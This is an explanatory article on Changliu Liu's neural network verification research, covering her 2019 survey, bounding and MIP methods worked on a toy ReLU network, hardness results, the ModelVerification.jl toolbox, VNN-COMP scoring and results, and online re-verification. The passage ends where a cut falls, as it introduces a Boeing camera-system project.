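# Changliu Liu's neural network verification research since the 2019 survey

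## How a property of a neural network is proved, and where Liu's work began

Changliu Liu is an associate professor in the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where she leads the Intelligent Control Lab. Much of her research is on neural network verification, which means proving mathematically that a network's outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a given set. Engineers more often test a network by running it on many sample inputs and checking the results. Testing can expose a fault, but it can also miss faults between the samples, because a small change to an input can flip a network's answer.

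Liu was a postdoc at the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL) in 2018 and moved to Carnegie Mellon in January 2019, according to the biography on the Intelligent Control Lab's *Professor Changliu Liu* page. Her survey of the field first circulated that year. The revised version, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020), rewrites eighteen published methods in a single notation and traces them to three basic ideas. Reachability methods pass the whole input set through the network, layer by layer, and examine the resulting output set. Optimisation methods treat the network as a list of constraints and look for an input that violates the property. Search methods split the problem into smaller ones, usually applying reachability or optimisation to each. Liu's co-authors on the revision (Tomer Arnon, Christopher Lazarus, Christopher Strong, Clark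 Barrett and Mykel Kochenderfer) were all at Stanford.

The survey was accompanied by NeuralVerification.jl, a library of short, readable versions of the surveyed methods in the programming language Julia, so that a student can compare the mathematics with a working program. The Stanford laboratory released the library publicly in January 2019, as Synced's *Stanford Open Sources Neural Network Verification Project* (2019) reported. *NeuralVerification.jl* (Liu, Arnon and colleagues, 2019), a paper describing the library, was presented at a machine learning workshop that May and won the workshop's Best Applied Paper Award.

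### Specifications and a network small enough to check by hand

A verification problem has three parts: a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of allowed outputs. Write f(X) for the reachable set, meaning all the outputs the network can produce from X. The specification is then

f(X) ⊆ Y,

which says that every input in X gives an output in Y. For an image classifier, X might be all images that differ from a certain photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, and Y all outputs in which the correct label scores highest.

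Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, use a toy network that shows most of the difficulties. It has one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(−2x) + ReLU(x), where ReLU(a) = max(0, a).

The inputs run over X = [−5, 3] and the allowed outputs are Y = [−2, 12]. A graph shows the output falling from 10 at x = −5 to 0 at x = 0, then rising to 3 at x = 3. The reachable set is therefore [0, 10], which lies inside Y, so the specification holds. A network with hundreds of inputs can't be graphed this way, so a verifier needs a procedure that doesn't rely on a graph.

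### Interval arithmetic, and what "proved" means

The procedure that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. Multiplying by a positive weight keeps the bounds in order, and multiplying by a negative weight swaps them. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both bounds gives the bounds after activation. In the toy network, −2x lies in [−6, 10], so ReLU(−2x) lies in [0, 10], and the other neuron, ReLU(x), lies in [0, 3]. Adding the two intervals gives [0, 13].

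That interval contains every possible output, so it is an over-approximation of the reachable set. But it extends past 12, so it does not prove the property. The interval is too wide because the calculation adds the two maxima as if they could occur at the same input, when ReLU(−2x) reaches 10 only at x = −5 and ReLU(x) reaches 3 only at x = 3.

A verifier is sound if the specification holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". Interval arithmetic is sound because the interval it computes contains the reachable set, so if the interval fits inside Y, the reachable set does too. A verifier is complete if it settles every question given enough time. Liu and colleagues define this as never returning "unknown" and returning "violated" only when there is a violation. Interval arithmetic is not complete, as the toy network shows.

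In NeuralVerification.jl, the simplest reachability solvers return "violated" whenever the computed set is not inside Y, so without splitting, they would raise a false alarm on the toy network. SISL's documentation for the library warns that all its algorithms are sound but most are not complete. But anyone can check a "violated" result that comes with a specific bad input by running the network on that input.

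### Splitting the problem

The input interval can be cut at −1 and the output bounded separately on each half. On [−5, −1], −2x lies in [2, 10] and x is negative, so ReLU(x) is 0 and the output lies in [2, 10]. On [−1, 3], ReLU(−2x) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(x) in [0, 3], so the output lies in [0, 5]. Both output intervals fit inside [−2, 12], and the two halves cover every input, which proves the specification.

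The bound on the left half is exact because neither neuron can switch there. ReLU(−2x) is always on and ReLU(x) is always off, so the network is the line −2x. On the right half both neurons can still switch and the bound is loose (the true range is [0, 3]), but it is so far below 12 that the looseness doesn't matter.

In branch and bound, the verifier splits any piece it cannot settle, bounds the new pieces, and repeats until every piece passes, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out. The bounds can also rule out pieces, for example when the aim is to find the network's largest output. Evaluating f(−5) gives 10, and no input in the right half can give more than 5, so the verifier can drop that half. The upper bound on the left half is also 10, so the maximum is exactly 10.

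Splitting the input range takes little computation when a network has only one input. But an image of a handwritten digit from the standard MNIST collection has 784 pixels, and halving the range of each pixel once would produce 2^784 pieces. For networks with this many inputs, it often makes more sense to split on whether a neuron is on or off, which requires an exact description of the neuron.

### Writing a ReLU as constraints

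Mixed integer programming (MIP) is optimisation under linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take the neuron z = ReLU(−2x), whose value before activation lies in [−6, 10], and give it a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. Four inequalities then describe it:

- z ≥ −2x
- z ≥ 0
- z ≤ −2x + 6(1 − δ)
- z ≤ 10δ

When δ = 1, the neuron is on. The third inequality becomes z ≤ −2x, which together with z ≥ −2x gives z = −2x, and z ≥ 0 then requires x ≤ 0. When δ = 0, the neuron is off. The fourth inequality becomes z ≤ 0, which together with z ≥ 0 gives z = 0, and z ≥ −2x then requires x ≥ 0. The constraints allow no other behaviour, so the encoding is exact.

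The constants 6 and 10 come from the interval bounds, and a MIP verifier is sound only if such constants are large enough. If 10 were replaced by 8, δ = 1 would force z ≤ 8, which would exclude every input below −4 without warning. The solver would then report a proof that the output never exceeds 9, which is false.

To check the specification, the verifier encodes both neurons, adds −5 ≤ x ≤ 3, and looks for a solution with an output above 12, then for one below −2. Two neurons allow four combinations:

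| ReLU(−2x) | ReLU(x) | Inputs that fit | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | −5 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 to 10 |
| off | on | 0 ≤ x ≤ 3 | 0 to 3 |
| on | on | x = 0 | 0 |
| off | off | x = 0 | 0 |

None of them leaves [−2, 12], so no counterexample exists.

Whole-number variables are what make a MIP slow. Suppose δ may take any value between 0 and 1. The fourth inequality then says δ ≥ z/10 and the third says δ ≤ (−2x + 6 − z)/6. A suitable δ exists exactly when the first of these limits does not exceed the second, which simplifies to

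z ≤ (5/8)(−2x + 6).

Along with z ≥ −2x and z ≥ 0, this describes a triangle with corners at (−6, 0), (0, 0) and (10, 10), where the horizontal axis is −2x and the vertical axis is z. The real neuron follows the two lower edges, while the relaxed one can take any point in the triangle. At x = 0, the real neuron outputs 0, but the relaxed one can output as much as 3.75. The relaxation is less exact, but it turns the problem into a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

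On the toy network, the triangle relaxation gives a tighter bound than interval arithmetic because it keeps both neurons tied to the same x. The same steps give ReLU(x) ≤ (3/8)(x + 5), and adding the two upper limits gives f(x) ≤ 5.625 − 0.875x. This bound never exceeds 10 over [−5, 3], so a linear program proves the specification without any splitting. The relaxation can still be loose for other networks. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) never exceeds 0, but its relaxation allows values up to 1.875 over the same inputs. Solvers deal with such gaps by branch and bound over neurons, fixing one δ at a time to 0 and to 1 and solving the relaxation again for each value.

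Tighter bounds also take longer to compute. Liu and colleagues timed both approaches on an MNIST network with ten hidden layers of 20 neurons. Interval arithmetic took 97 microseconds and gave the loosest bounds of any method they compared. Applying the triangle relaxation to every neuron gave the tightest bounds but took about 30 seconds, roughly 300,000 times as long.

### Why exact checking is expensive

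Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a correct "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every other problem with such certificates, but no one knows such a method. Guy Katz and colleagues presented the result in 2017 with their verifier Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and repaired gaps in the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.

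Katz and colleagues used the bad input itself as the certificate, but they did not show that the real numbers in it could be written down briefly. Sälzer and Lange's repair uses the on/off pattern of the ReLUs instead. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program either finds a bad input or shows that the pattern allows none. The hard part is therefore choosing the pattern, and a network with a bounded number of ReLUs can be checked in polynomial time.

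To show that the problem is as hard as anything in its class, they translated 3SAT into it. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true/false variables or their negations with "or", and the task is to find values that make every clause true. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1. Small groups of neurons compute the clauses, and the output specification requires that all of them come out true. What remains is to stop an input from taking a value like 0.4. For this they add the piece

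ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which equals 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1, and they require it to equal 0. A satisfying assignment then exists exactly when the network has an input that meets the constraints. Restricting the architecture does not help much. In the journal version, Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that the problem remains NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output.

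A verifier that branches on neurons may need to check two cases for each undecided ReLU, meaning one whose bounds straddle zero, so k undecided ReLUs may need 2^k cases. The toy network has two, which give the four rows in the table. ACAS Xu, a standard test network for aircraft collision avoidance, has 300 ReLUs, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90. In practice, bounds settle many neurons in advance and the search prunes many combinations, which is why so much of the field's effort goes into better bounds.

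Later theory has ruled out some ways that verification might have been easy, such as restricting it to networks with few inputs. For a fixed number of layers, listing all the linear pieces of a network with n hidden neurons and d inputs takes time that grows like n raised to a multiple of d. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that no method can do essentially better, assuming that 3SAT takes exponential time. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, examined whether hard cases depend on exact weights. The paper proved that even with a little random noise added to the weights, no exact verifier is fast on average over the noise for every starting network, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all of NP. Both are worst-case results, so how hard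 it is to verify a typical trained network remains a question for experiments.

### Where the survey stopped

The survey's experiments showed that completeness and readable code both slowed verification. On a cut-down collision-avoidance property, Reluplex, which is complete, took 2,911 seconds to return "holds". ConvDual, an incomplete method based on a relaxation, returned the same answer in 0.0004 seconds. MIPVerify, a complete method that uses the exact encoding above, had not finished after 24 hours. On 150 robustness properties of MNIST networks, the library's versions of Planet, Reluplex and ReluVal finished none within the limit of 2,500 seconds each. These times are a poor guide to the speed of the original tools. Liu and colleagues noted that "readability was favored over speed" and that some of their versions were simplified and could be slower. The library also handled only feedforward,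 fully connected networks. *ModelVerification.jl* (Wei, Marzari and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the library's successor, called the old library's performance suboptimal and attributed this to its teaching purpose.

Even a faster solver could only prove properties of a finished network on a set of inputs chosen beforehand. Wei and Liu point out that a camera captures images that nobody specified in advance, and that some robots keep learning after deployment. In the toy network, a small change to either the input or the weights breaks the specification. If the input drifts to −6.5, the output is 13. If the inputs stay the same but the weight −2 becomes −2.5, the output at x = −5 is 12.5. The earlier proof covers neither case. Verifying every possible input and every possible future network before deployment would be safe, but the problem is usually far too large to solve.

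Liu and colleagues also listed subjects the survey would not cover, including rounding error in the verifier's own arithmetic and retraining a network to meet a specification. For a roboticist, the largest omission is closed-loop safety. A controller's output can stay within its limits at every step while the robot still drifts into a wall, because the robot's position depends on how it moves and on many successive outputs. Proving that the robot avoids the wall requires a model of its motion as well as a specification for the network, and in much of Liu's later work that model is itself a neural network.

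## The ModelVerification.jl toolbox and the VNN-COMP competition

NeuralVerification.jl, the library that accompanied the 2019 survey, offered a short program for each published method. Its successor, ModelVerification.jl, separates the steps those methods share, so a user can combine different ways of bounding outputs and splitting inputs. Tianhao Wei led the design, implementation and evaluation. Luca Marzari led the writing with Wei and the documentation with Kai Yun, and Hanjiang Hu and Peizhi Niu worked on the code and experiments.

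### One call, step by step

The documentation by Wei and colleagues opens with a network that has one input, two small hidden layers and one output. The user loads it from a file, and the toolbox converts it into a model for Flux, a machine learning library in Julia. The input set is X = [−2.5, 2.5] and the output set is Y = [18.5, 114.5]. The user then picks three methods and passes them, along with the problem, to a single function:

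verify(search_method, split_method, solver, problem)

The example uses breadth-first search with a limit of 100 iterations, bisection as the split method, and the CROWN solver, which bounds the output with linear functions of the input. The run returns "holds". Y is exactly the range of outputs that the documentation expects, so any looser bounds would extend outside Y.

The three methods carry out branch and bound. The search method keeps a queue of input sets, or branches, that starts with only X. It takes a branch from the front, and the solver bounds the outputs for that branch. If the bounds do not fit inside Y, the split method divides the branch and the pieces go to the back of the queue. The run returns "violated" if the toolbox finds an input whose output lies outside Y, "holds" once the queue is empty, and "unknown" if the iterations run out first.

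Verifying the toy network from the previous section, f(x) = ReLU(−2x) + ReLU(x), with interval arithmetic as the solver takes three bounds. The first covers the whole input range and fails, and the other two cover one half each and succeed. With a limit of one iteration, the run would end in "unknown" even though the property is true, so an "unknown" may mean only that the limit was too low.

The search can also take several branches at a time, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound them in parallel. Besides giving a single answer, the toolbox can list all the unsafe regions of the input set. It can also plot the reachable set after each layer, which helps a user see where the bounds become loose.

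### Why the parts can be swapped

The design relies on Julia's multiple dispatch. Several functions can share one name, and Julia selects one based on the types of all the arguments. This suits verification because the right calculation depends on both the solver and the kind of layer. CROWN handles a ReLU layer differently from a convolution, and a solver that tracks boxes or polytopes handles both differently from CROWN. Each pairing has its own short function, so someone adding a solver writes functions for the layers it supports and doesn't need to change the search and splitting code.

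Unlike the old library, the toolbox covers convolutional networks, residual networks (ResNets) and neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs). A ResNet has connections that skip some layers and add an earlier result to a later one. Both terms of that sum depend on the same input, so bounding them separately gives loose bounds, as interval arithmetic did on the toy network. In a neural ODE, the network gives the rate at which a state changes, and integrating that rate over time gives the output, so the verifier has to bound the state's whole path. The solvers include CROWN, its successor β-CROWN, and methods that pass geometric sets through the layers, such as Ai2 and ImageStar.

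### Sets of images

Most robustness specifications let every pixel vary independently within a small range. But a shadow or a patch of dirt on a lens changes many pixels together. For such cases the toolbox has an input set called ImageConvexHull. The user supplies images x₁, …, xₖ, and the set contains every weighted average of them:

λ₁x₁ + … + λₖxₖ, where each λᵢ ≥ 0 and the λᵢ add up to 1.

Suppose the two images are a photograph and a copy with a black patch. The set then contains every stage of the patch fading in. Halfway through, every pixel under the patch has half its original value, so a pixel that was 0.8 in the photograph is 0.4. A 6×6 patch on a colour image covers 108 numbers. If these varied independently, the verifier would have to handle 108 directions, but the hull of the two images has only one.

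The smaller set is easier to verify, but the proof covers less. A patch one pixel further to the left needs a separate proof. Averages also model movement poorly, because averaging two photographs taken from different positions produces a double exposure rather than the view from a camera halfway between them.

### Two experiments

The paper on the toolbox reports two experiments. One used 100 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, with a 6×6 occlusion on each. On the ResNet2b network, the property held for 54 images, and the run took 93.51 seconds. On the larger ResNet4b, it held for 72, and the run took almost twelve times as long, at 1,086.40 seconds. No result was "unknown" on either network, so the counts of 54 and 72 reflect how robust the networks are. The absence of unknowns and the run times reflect the toolbox's own performance.

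The other experiment compared the toolbox with its rivals on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. It used property 1, which limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and checked it on all 45 networks. The mean times were:

| Tool | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| ModelVerification.jl | 3.34 |
| α,β-CROWN | 8.37 |
| PyRAT | 9.12 |
| Marabou | 13.60 |

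This evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The rivals' times came from the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, so the four tools did not run side by side. Startup time could account for much of the gap. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN and PyRAT each needed about 6 seconds on trivial networks. If the 2023 times include similar startup time, α,β-CROWN spent only two or three seconds on verification.

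The test is also narrow. The competition's ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances covering ten properties, and property 1 accounts for 45 of them. Each network has only five inputs and 300 neurons, which makes the benchmark easy by current standards. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 instances. The experiment therefore shows that the toolbox is quick on a small, well-studied problem, but not how it ranks on large networks. The toolbox paper lists a more comprehensive comparison, better use of GPUs and lower memory use as future work.

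The preprint appeared in 2024, followed by a revision in July 2025 and a version published by Springer that year. Users install the code from the lab's GitHub page through Julia's package manager. The documentation still describes the Python interface as "currently in development", which matters because most machine learning engineers work in Python.

### How VNN-COMP works

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has run every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one image classifier with 100 test images. Anyone may propose a benchmark, and the competing teams vote on the proposals. Benchmarks with at least half of the votes form the regular track, and the others with at least one vote form the extended track.

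Common file formats let every tool run on the same problem. Networks come in ONNX, a format that most machine learning libraries can export, and specifications come in VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample instead of the desired property. For the toy network, it would list −5 ≤ x ≤ 3 along with an output above 12 or below −2. If no input satisfies these conditions, the property holds.

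The organisers run all the tools themselves on rented Amazon machines. Each team chooses between machines of equal cost, for example one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, or one with 32 and a GPU. Teams also had to finalise their tools' parameters before the organisers published the final test sets. This prevents them from adjusting a tool to each test instance, but they can still tune it to each family of problems. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set the deadline for new benchmarks on 8 May and for tools on 30 June, which left about seven weeks for this tuning. Some teams tune their tools far more than others. NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool needs no tuning, and Kaulen and colleagues suggest that future editions aim to reduce it.

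A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect answer loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and add up each tool's scores across the benchmarks. Since 2025, tools have received no bonus for speed within the time limit.

The penalty is large enough to outweigh many correct answers, because a verifier that is occasionally wrong is of little use for safety. In 2026, NeuralSAT answered 963 of the 1,080 instances in a sentence-classification benchmark correctly, which earned 9,630 points. But it had 86 penalties, which took away 12,900, so its score was 0.

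A false "holds" is harder to catch than a false "violated". A tool that returns "violated" must supply the input that breaks the property, and the organisers run the network on it. They have no such check for "holds", so a false proof incurs no penalty unless another tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks help expose false proofs. SAT ReLU turns 3SAT formulas with known answers into networks, much as the hardness proof in the previous section does. SoundnessBench contains only violated properties, some with counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find, so any "holds" probably indicates a bug. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

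In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but satisfied it on another because the machines rounded differently. They published a strict ranking and one with a tolerance of one millionth, and NNV and nnenum swapped places between the two. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers cannot use the counterexample to penalise another tool for reporting that the property holds.

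### α,β-CROWN, the leading rival

α,β-CROWN has the best record in recent editions. It had the highest score as early as 2021, according to an award notice from VNN-COMP (2021). Its team that year included Huan Zhang and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon, Liu's university. Zhang now advises the team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

The toy network shows what the two Greek letters stand for. CROWN replaces each undecided ReLU with a straight line above it and another below it, so the network's output lies between two linear functions of the input. The upper line is the sloping edge of the triangle in the previous section. The lower line for ReLU(a) can be αa for any α between 0 and 1, because ReLU(a) never falls below it. A common rule sets α to 1 if the neuron's input range extends further above zero than below, and to 0 otherwise. The input to ReLU(−2x) ranges from −6 to 10,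 so its α is 1. The input to ReLU(x) ranges from −5 to 3, so its α is 0. The lower bound on the output is then −2x, which falls to −6 at x = 3. This is below −2, so CROWN with this rule can't prove the specification without splitting.

α-CROWN adjusts the slopes to improve the final bound. Setting both slopes to 0 raises the lower bound to 0, and since the upper bound is 10, the proof is complete.

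The β part handles splits on neurons. Suppose branch and bound fixes ReLU(x) as off, which means x ≤ 0. The bound −2x still falls to −6 over the full range, at x = 3, which this branch excludes. β-CROWN adds a term βx with β ≥ 0. On this branch the term is never positive, so −2x + βx remains a valid lower bound, and β = 2 raises it from −6 to 0. With one input, cutting the input range at 0 would be simpler, but a condition on a neuron deep inside a network does not correspond to such a simple cut. These calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, so a GPU can process many branches at once without calling a linear programming solver for each.

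### The 2025 and 2026 results

Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. There were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, up from 12 and 8 in 2024 (*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, 2024). The 2026 competition, held in Lisbon in July, drew eleven teams with 13 tools and had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. The 2025 regular-track scores below use the strict ranking. The highest possible score was 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026.

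| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |

With the small tolerance, α,β-CROWN scored 1,600 in 2025, which means it was first or tied for first on every regular benchmark. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances.

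The more surprising result was the second place of Vibecheck, a newcomer. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines known techniques, including slope optimisation in the style of α-CROWN, with a GPU-based branch and bound solver that its developers think may be new. It settled 3,108 regular instances with no incorrect results. If an AI agent can help two people build a verifier this good in two months, a research toolbox has less to gain from competing on speed. Readable code and easily recombined parts, which ModelVerification.jl was designed to offer, may matter more.

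Another entry, SuperSimple, settled 1,551 regular instances, or 46 percent, without any splitting. It only searches for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds. Much of the competition is now routine, so a high success rate on one chosen benchmark is weak evidence of a verifier's quality. Common rules across many benchmarks give a much better comparison.

### Liu's part in the competition

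Liu's visible role in VNN-COMP was largest in the early years. Liu is listed on the competition's *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* page as a co-author of the reports for 2021, 2022 and 2023, and of an overview of the first three years. Stanley Bak and Taylor Johnson co-wrote all four. Liu is not an author of the 2024, 2025 or 2026 reports or a member of the 2026 organising committee, but co-organised a half-day session at the AAAI conference in Singapore in January 2026 that taught newcomers how to propose benchmarks and enter tools.

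ModelVerification.jl did not compete in VNN-COMP in 2025 or 2026, so it has no score from either year to compare with those of α,β-CROWN or PyRAT. The lab has contributed problems instead. Hanjiang Hu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Illinois proposed MetaRoom, which tests whether an image classifier's output stays the same when a camera moves slightly, in some cases by a hundredth of a millimetre. Liu and Wei also co-wrote a 2024 paper on NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks for databases and video streaming.

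The lab's most distinctive benchmark is Cersyve, which Yujie Yang, Hu, Wei, Shengbo Eben Li and Liu proposed and which was in the regular track in both 2025 and 2026. It checks a safety certificate, a network that marks which states of a controlled system are safe, over the entire bounded state space, whereas most benchmarks check only a small region around a data point or part of the input space. The network file includes the system's motion, controller and safety limits, so an ordinary verifier can handle the problem without any special support for control problems.

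In 2026 the benchmark had 12 instances. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT settled all of them, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. PyRAT and CORA each missed one proof, and five of the twelve tools with a recorded result produced no proofs. The counterexamples were much easier to find, and nine tools found all six. These systems have only two to six state variables, so the benchmark doesn't yet show whether even the leading tools can cover the whole state space of a robot with dozens.

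## Faster verification when inputs or weights change, and a certified vision system

In 2021, Wei and Liu proposed online verification, which handles changing inputs and weights by verifying the network again at every time step while the system runs. It reuses the previous proof to save time.

Write X(t) for the input set at time t, f_t for the network at that time and Y(t) for the allowed outputs. Instead of covering every future case in advance, online verification proves only

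f_t(X(t)) ⊆ Y(t)

at each step, before the system uses the output. For a video classifier, X(t) might contain only images close to the current frame. The proof has to finish quickly, but consecutive problems are usually similar. Wei and Liu treat two kinds of change separately: domain shift, where the inputs change and the network stays the same, and network updates, where the weights change and the input set stays the same.

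### Reusing a proof on the example network

The earlier proof for f(x) = ReLU(−2x) + ReLU(x) split the inputs [−5, 3] at −1. The outputs lay in [2, 10] on the left branch and [0, 5] on the right, both inside the allowed set [−2, 12]. Suppose the input set grows to [−6, 3].

Branch management keeps the old split. The right branch is still [−1, 3], so its bound holds. The verifier recomputes only the left branch, now [−6, −1], and gets [2, 12], which just fits. This avoids repeating the search for a good split, which matters because computing reachable sets took up to 99.4 percent of the time in Wei and Liu's experiments. The old split may not suit the new inputs, so the algorithm builds a new one when the proved share of the input set falls below a threshold.

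Perturbation tolerance can make even the left branch's calculation unnecessary. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. The steepest slope of f is −2, so its constant is 2. Every input in [−6, −1] is within 1 of the old branch [−5, −1], so the outputs can move by at most 2, and [2, 10] widens to at most [0, 12]. Engineers can also calculate the allowed drift in advance. The old upper bound is 2 below the limit of 12, and dividing that 2 by the Lipschitz constant gives an allowed drift of 1. Since the network stays the same under domain shift, they can compute the constant before deployment.

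The verifier can also bound a larger branch than the current problem requires. For example, it can enlarge the branch [−5, −1] to [−6, 0], where the outputs lie in [0, 12]. This result then covers any later branch inside [−6, 0], and a linear program can check whether a branch is contained in it.

Interval weights do the same for network updates. If the interval [−2.1, −1.9] replaces the weight −2, interval arithmetic gives outputs in [1.9, 10.5] on the original left branch and [0, 5.1] on the right. This proof covers every weight in the interval, so changing −2 to −2.1 needs no new calculation. The interval could not extend to −2.5, because that weight violates the specification.

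Incremental computation helps when only the last layer changes, as is common in fine-tuning. The verifier stores the bounds for the last unchanged layer and starts from them. On the original left branch, ReLU(−2x) lies in [2, 10] and ReLU(x) is 0. If the output layer's weight on ReLU(−2x) rises from 1 to 1.1, multiplying the stored bounds by 1.1 gives [2.2, 11].

Enlarged sets and interval networks take time to build, so Wei and Liu build the next one in the background while the current one is still valid. They prove that enough parallel processes can finish each one in time if the change per step stays below a known limit.

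### The measured gains

The main test ran for 100 time steps on a network that predicts human motion. The network has four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and uses three past velocities to predict the next three. The specification limits the predicted velocities and accelerations. Coverage is the share of randomly sampled inputs that fall in a branch the verifier has proved safe.

| Change | Methods | Mean time (seconds) | Coverage |
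|---|---|---|---|
| Domain shift | None | 11.234 | 99.93% |
| Domain shift | Branch management, Lipschitz bound | 1.443 | 100.0% |
| Domain shift | The same plus enlarged input sets | 0.954 | 97.01% |
| Network updates | None | 11.55 | 93.70% |
| Network updates | Branch management, interval weights | 0.434 | 93.14% |
| Last layer only | None | 11.402 | 94.38% |
| Last layer only | Branch management, interval weights, stored layers | 0.121 | 93.67% |

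The fastest combinations made verification about 12 times faster for domain shift, 27 times faster for general network updates and 94 times faster for last-layer updates. Wei and Liu's figure of "up to 100×" therefore applies only to fine-tuning.

Coverage matters more than these ratios for safety. The specification requires every input to be safe, so 97 percent coverage does not prove it. For domain shift, the fastest combination with full measured coverage was about eight times faster than the baseline. For network updates, no combination reached full coverage. Most of that gap existed without acceleration, and the faster methods widened it by less than one percentage point.

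A second test verified an image classifier while the image grew darker by 1/256 per step. Branch management cut the mean time from 64.0 to 36.9 seconds. When the weights changed instead, branch management and interval weights together cut the mean time from 74.8 to 7.8 seconds. But the classifier was not robust, and the verifier easily found violations on some branches. The Lipschitz bound and enlarged input sets both need a branch that was previously safe, so Wei and Liu couldn't test them here. These results are evidence of faster verification on images, but they don't show that the classifier stays provably safe as the image darkens.

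When Wei and Liu increased the rate of change up to fivefold, every method lost some of its advantage except branch management for changing weights, whose splits depended only on the input set. The Lipschitz bound also helped less on deeper and wider networks, because their Lipschitz constants were larger.

The absolute times are less informative than the ratios because the code extended NeuralVerification.jl, the slow teaching library. Still, even the fastest result in the table exceeds the 0.033 seconds available per frame from a camera recording 30 frames per second. If the verifier finds a violation, the system must stop and repair the network. Wei and Liu leave the repair to future work, which is a serious gap for a moving robot that cannot always stop safely.

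### Other ways to reuse a proof

Other researchers have since applied reuse to newer verifiers. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) introduced IVAN, which starts the search on an updated network from the final search tree of the original proof.

It also uses the original proof to assess which splits were effective. The verifier still bounds every remaining piece for the new weights, so an outdated split cannot produce a false proof, though it can slow verification. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) adapts this idea to a series of related questions about one unchanged network.

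In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse conflicts, which are combinations of on and off neurons that cannot lead to a bad output. On the example network with inputs [−5, 3], no input that turns ReLU(−2x) on gives an output above 12. This also holds on [−5, 2], so a verifier can skip that case. On [−6.5, 3], the output reaches 13, so the verifier cannot reuse the conflict. Elsaleh and colleagues prove that reuse is sound if the network stays the same and the new question covers a subset of the old inputs and bad outputs. Online verification often breaks these conditions because inputs drift outside the old set or the weights change.

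When the condition holds, the gains are useful but modest. The average time to find how far an MNIST image can change before the network labels it differently fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds. For a spacecraft-docking problem that required repeated input splitting, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

Reuse can also slow a verifier down. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied templates, which are sets of values at a hidden layer that a verifier has already proved safe. If a new query's values at that layer fit inside a template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. In a network with L layers of equal cost, a template after layer k that catches a fraction ρ of queries saves

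ρ(L − k)/L

of the work, minus the time spent building and checking templates. With seven layers, a template after layer 2 that catches 80 percent of queries saves 57 percent before those costs.

An existing method with templates at fixed layers ranged from 1.91 times faster to 14 percent slower than using no templates. Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, tries 200 sample queries per image to decide whether to use templates and where to put them. It was 1.13 times faster on average than the fixed-layer method. These gains are far below Wei and Liu's, partly because the verifier in these tests did no splitting, so there was no repeated splitting to avoid.

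### From an aircraft's position to limits on pixels

All these methods start from a given specification. Writing one is hard for a camera system because the requirement usually concerns a physical quantity that the network doesn't output directly. Liu's group worked on such a case with Boeing from 2023 to 2024, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Enhancing and Verifying the Robustness of Learning-based Systems* page.

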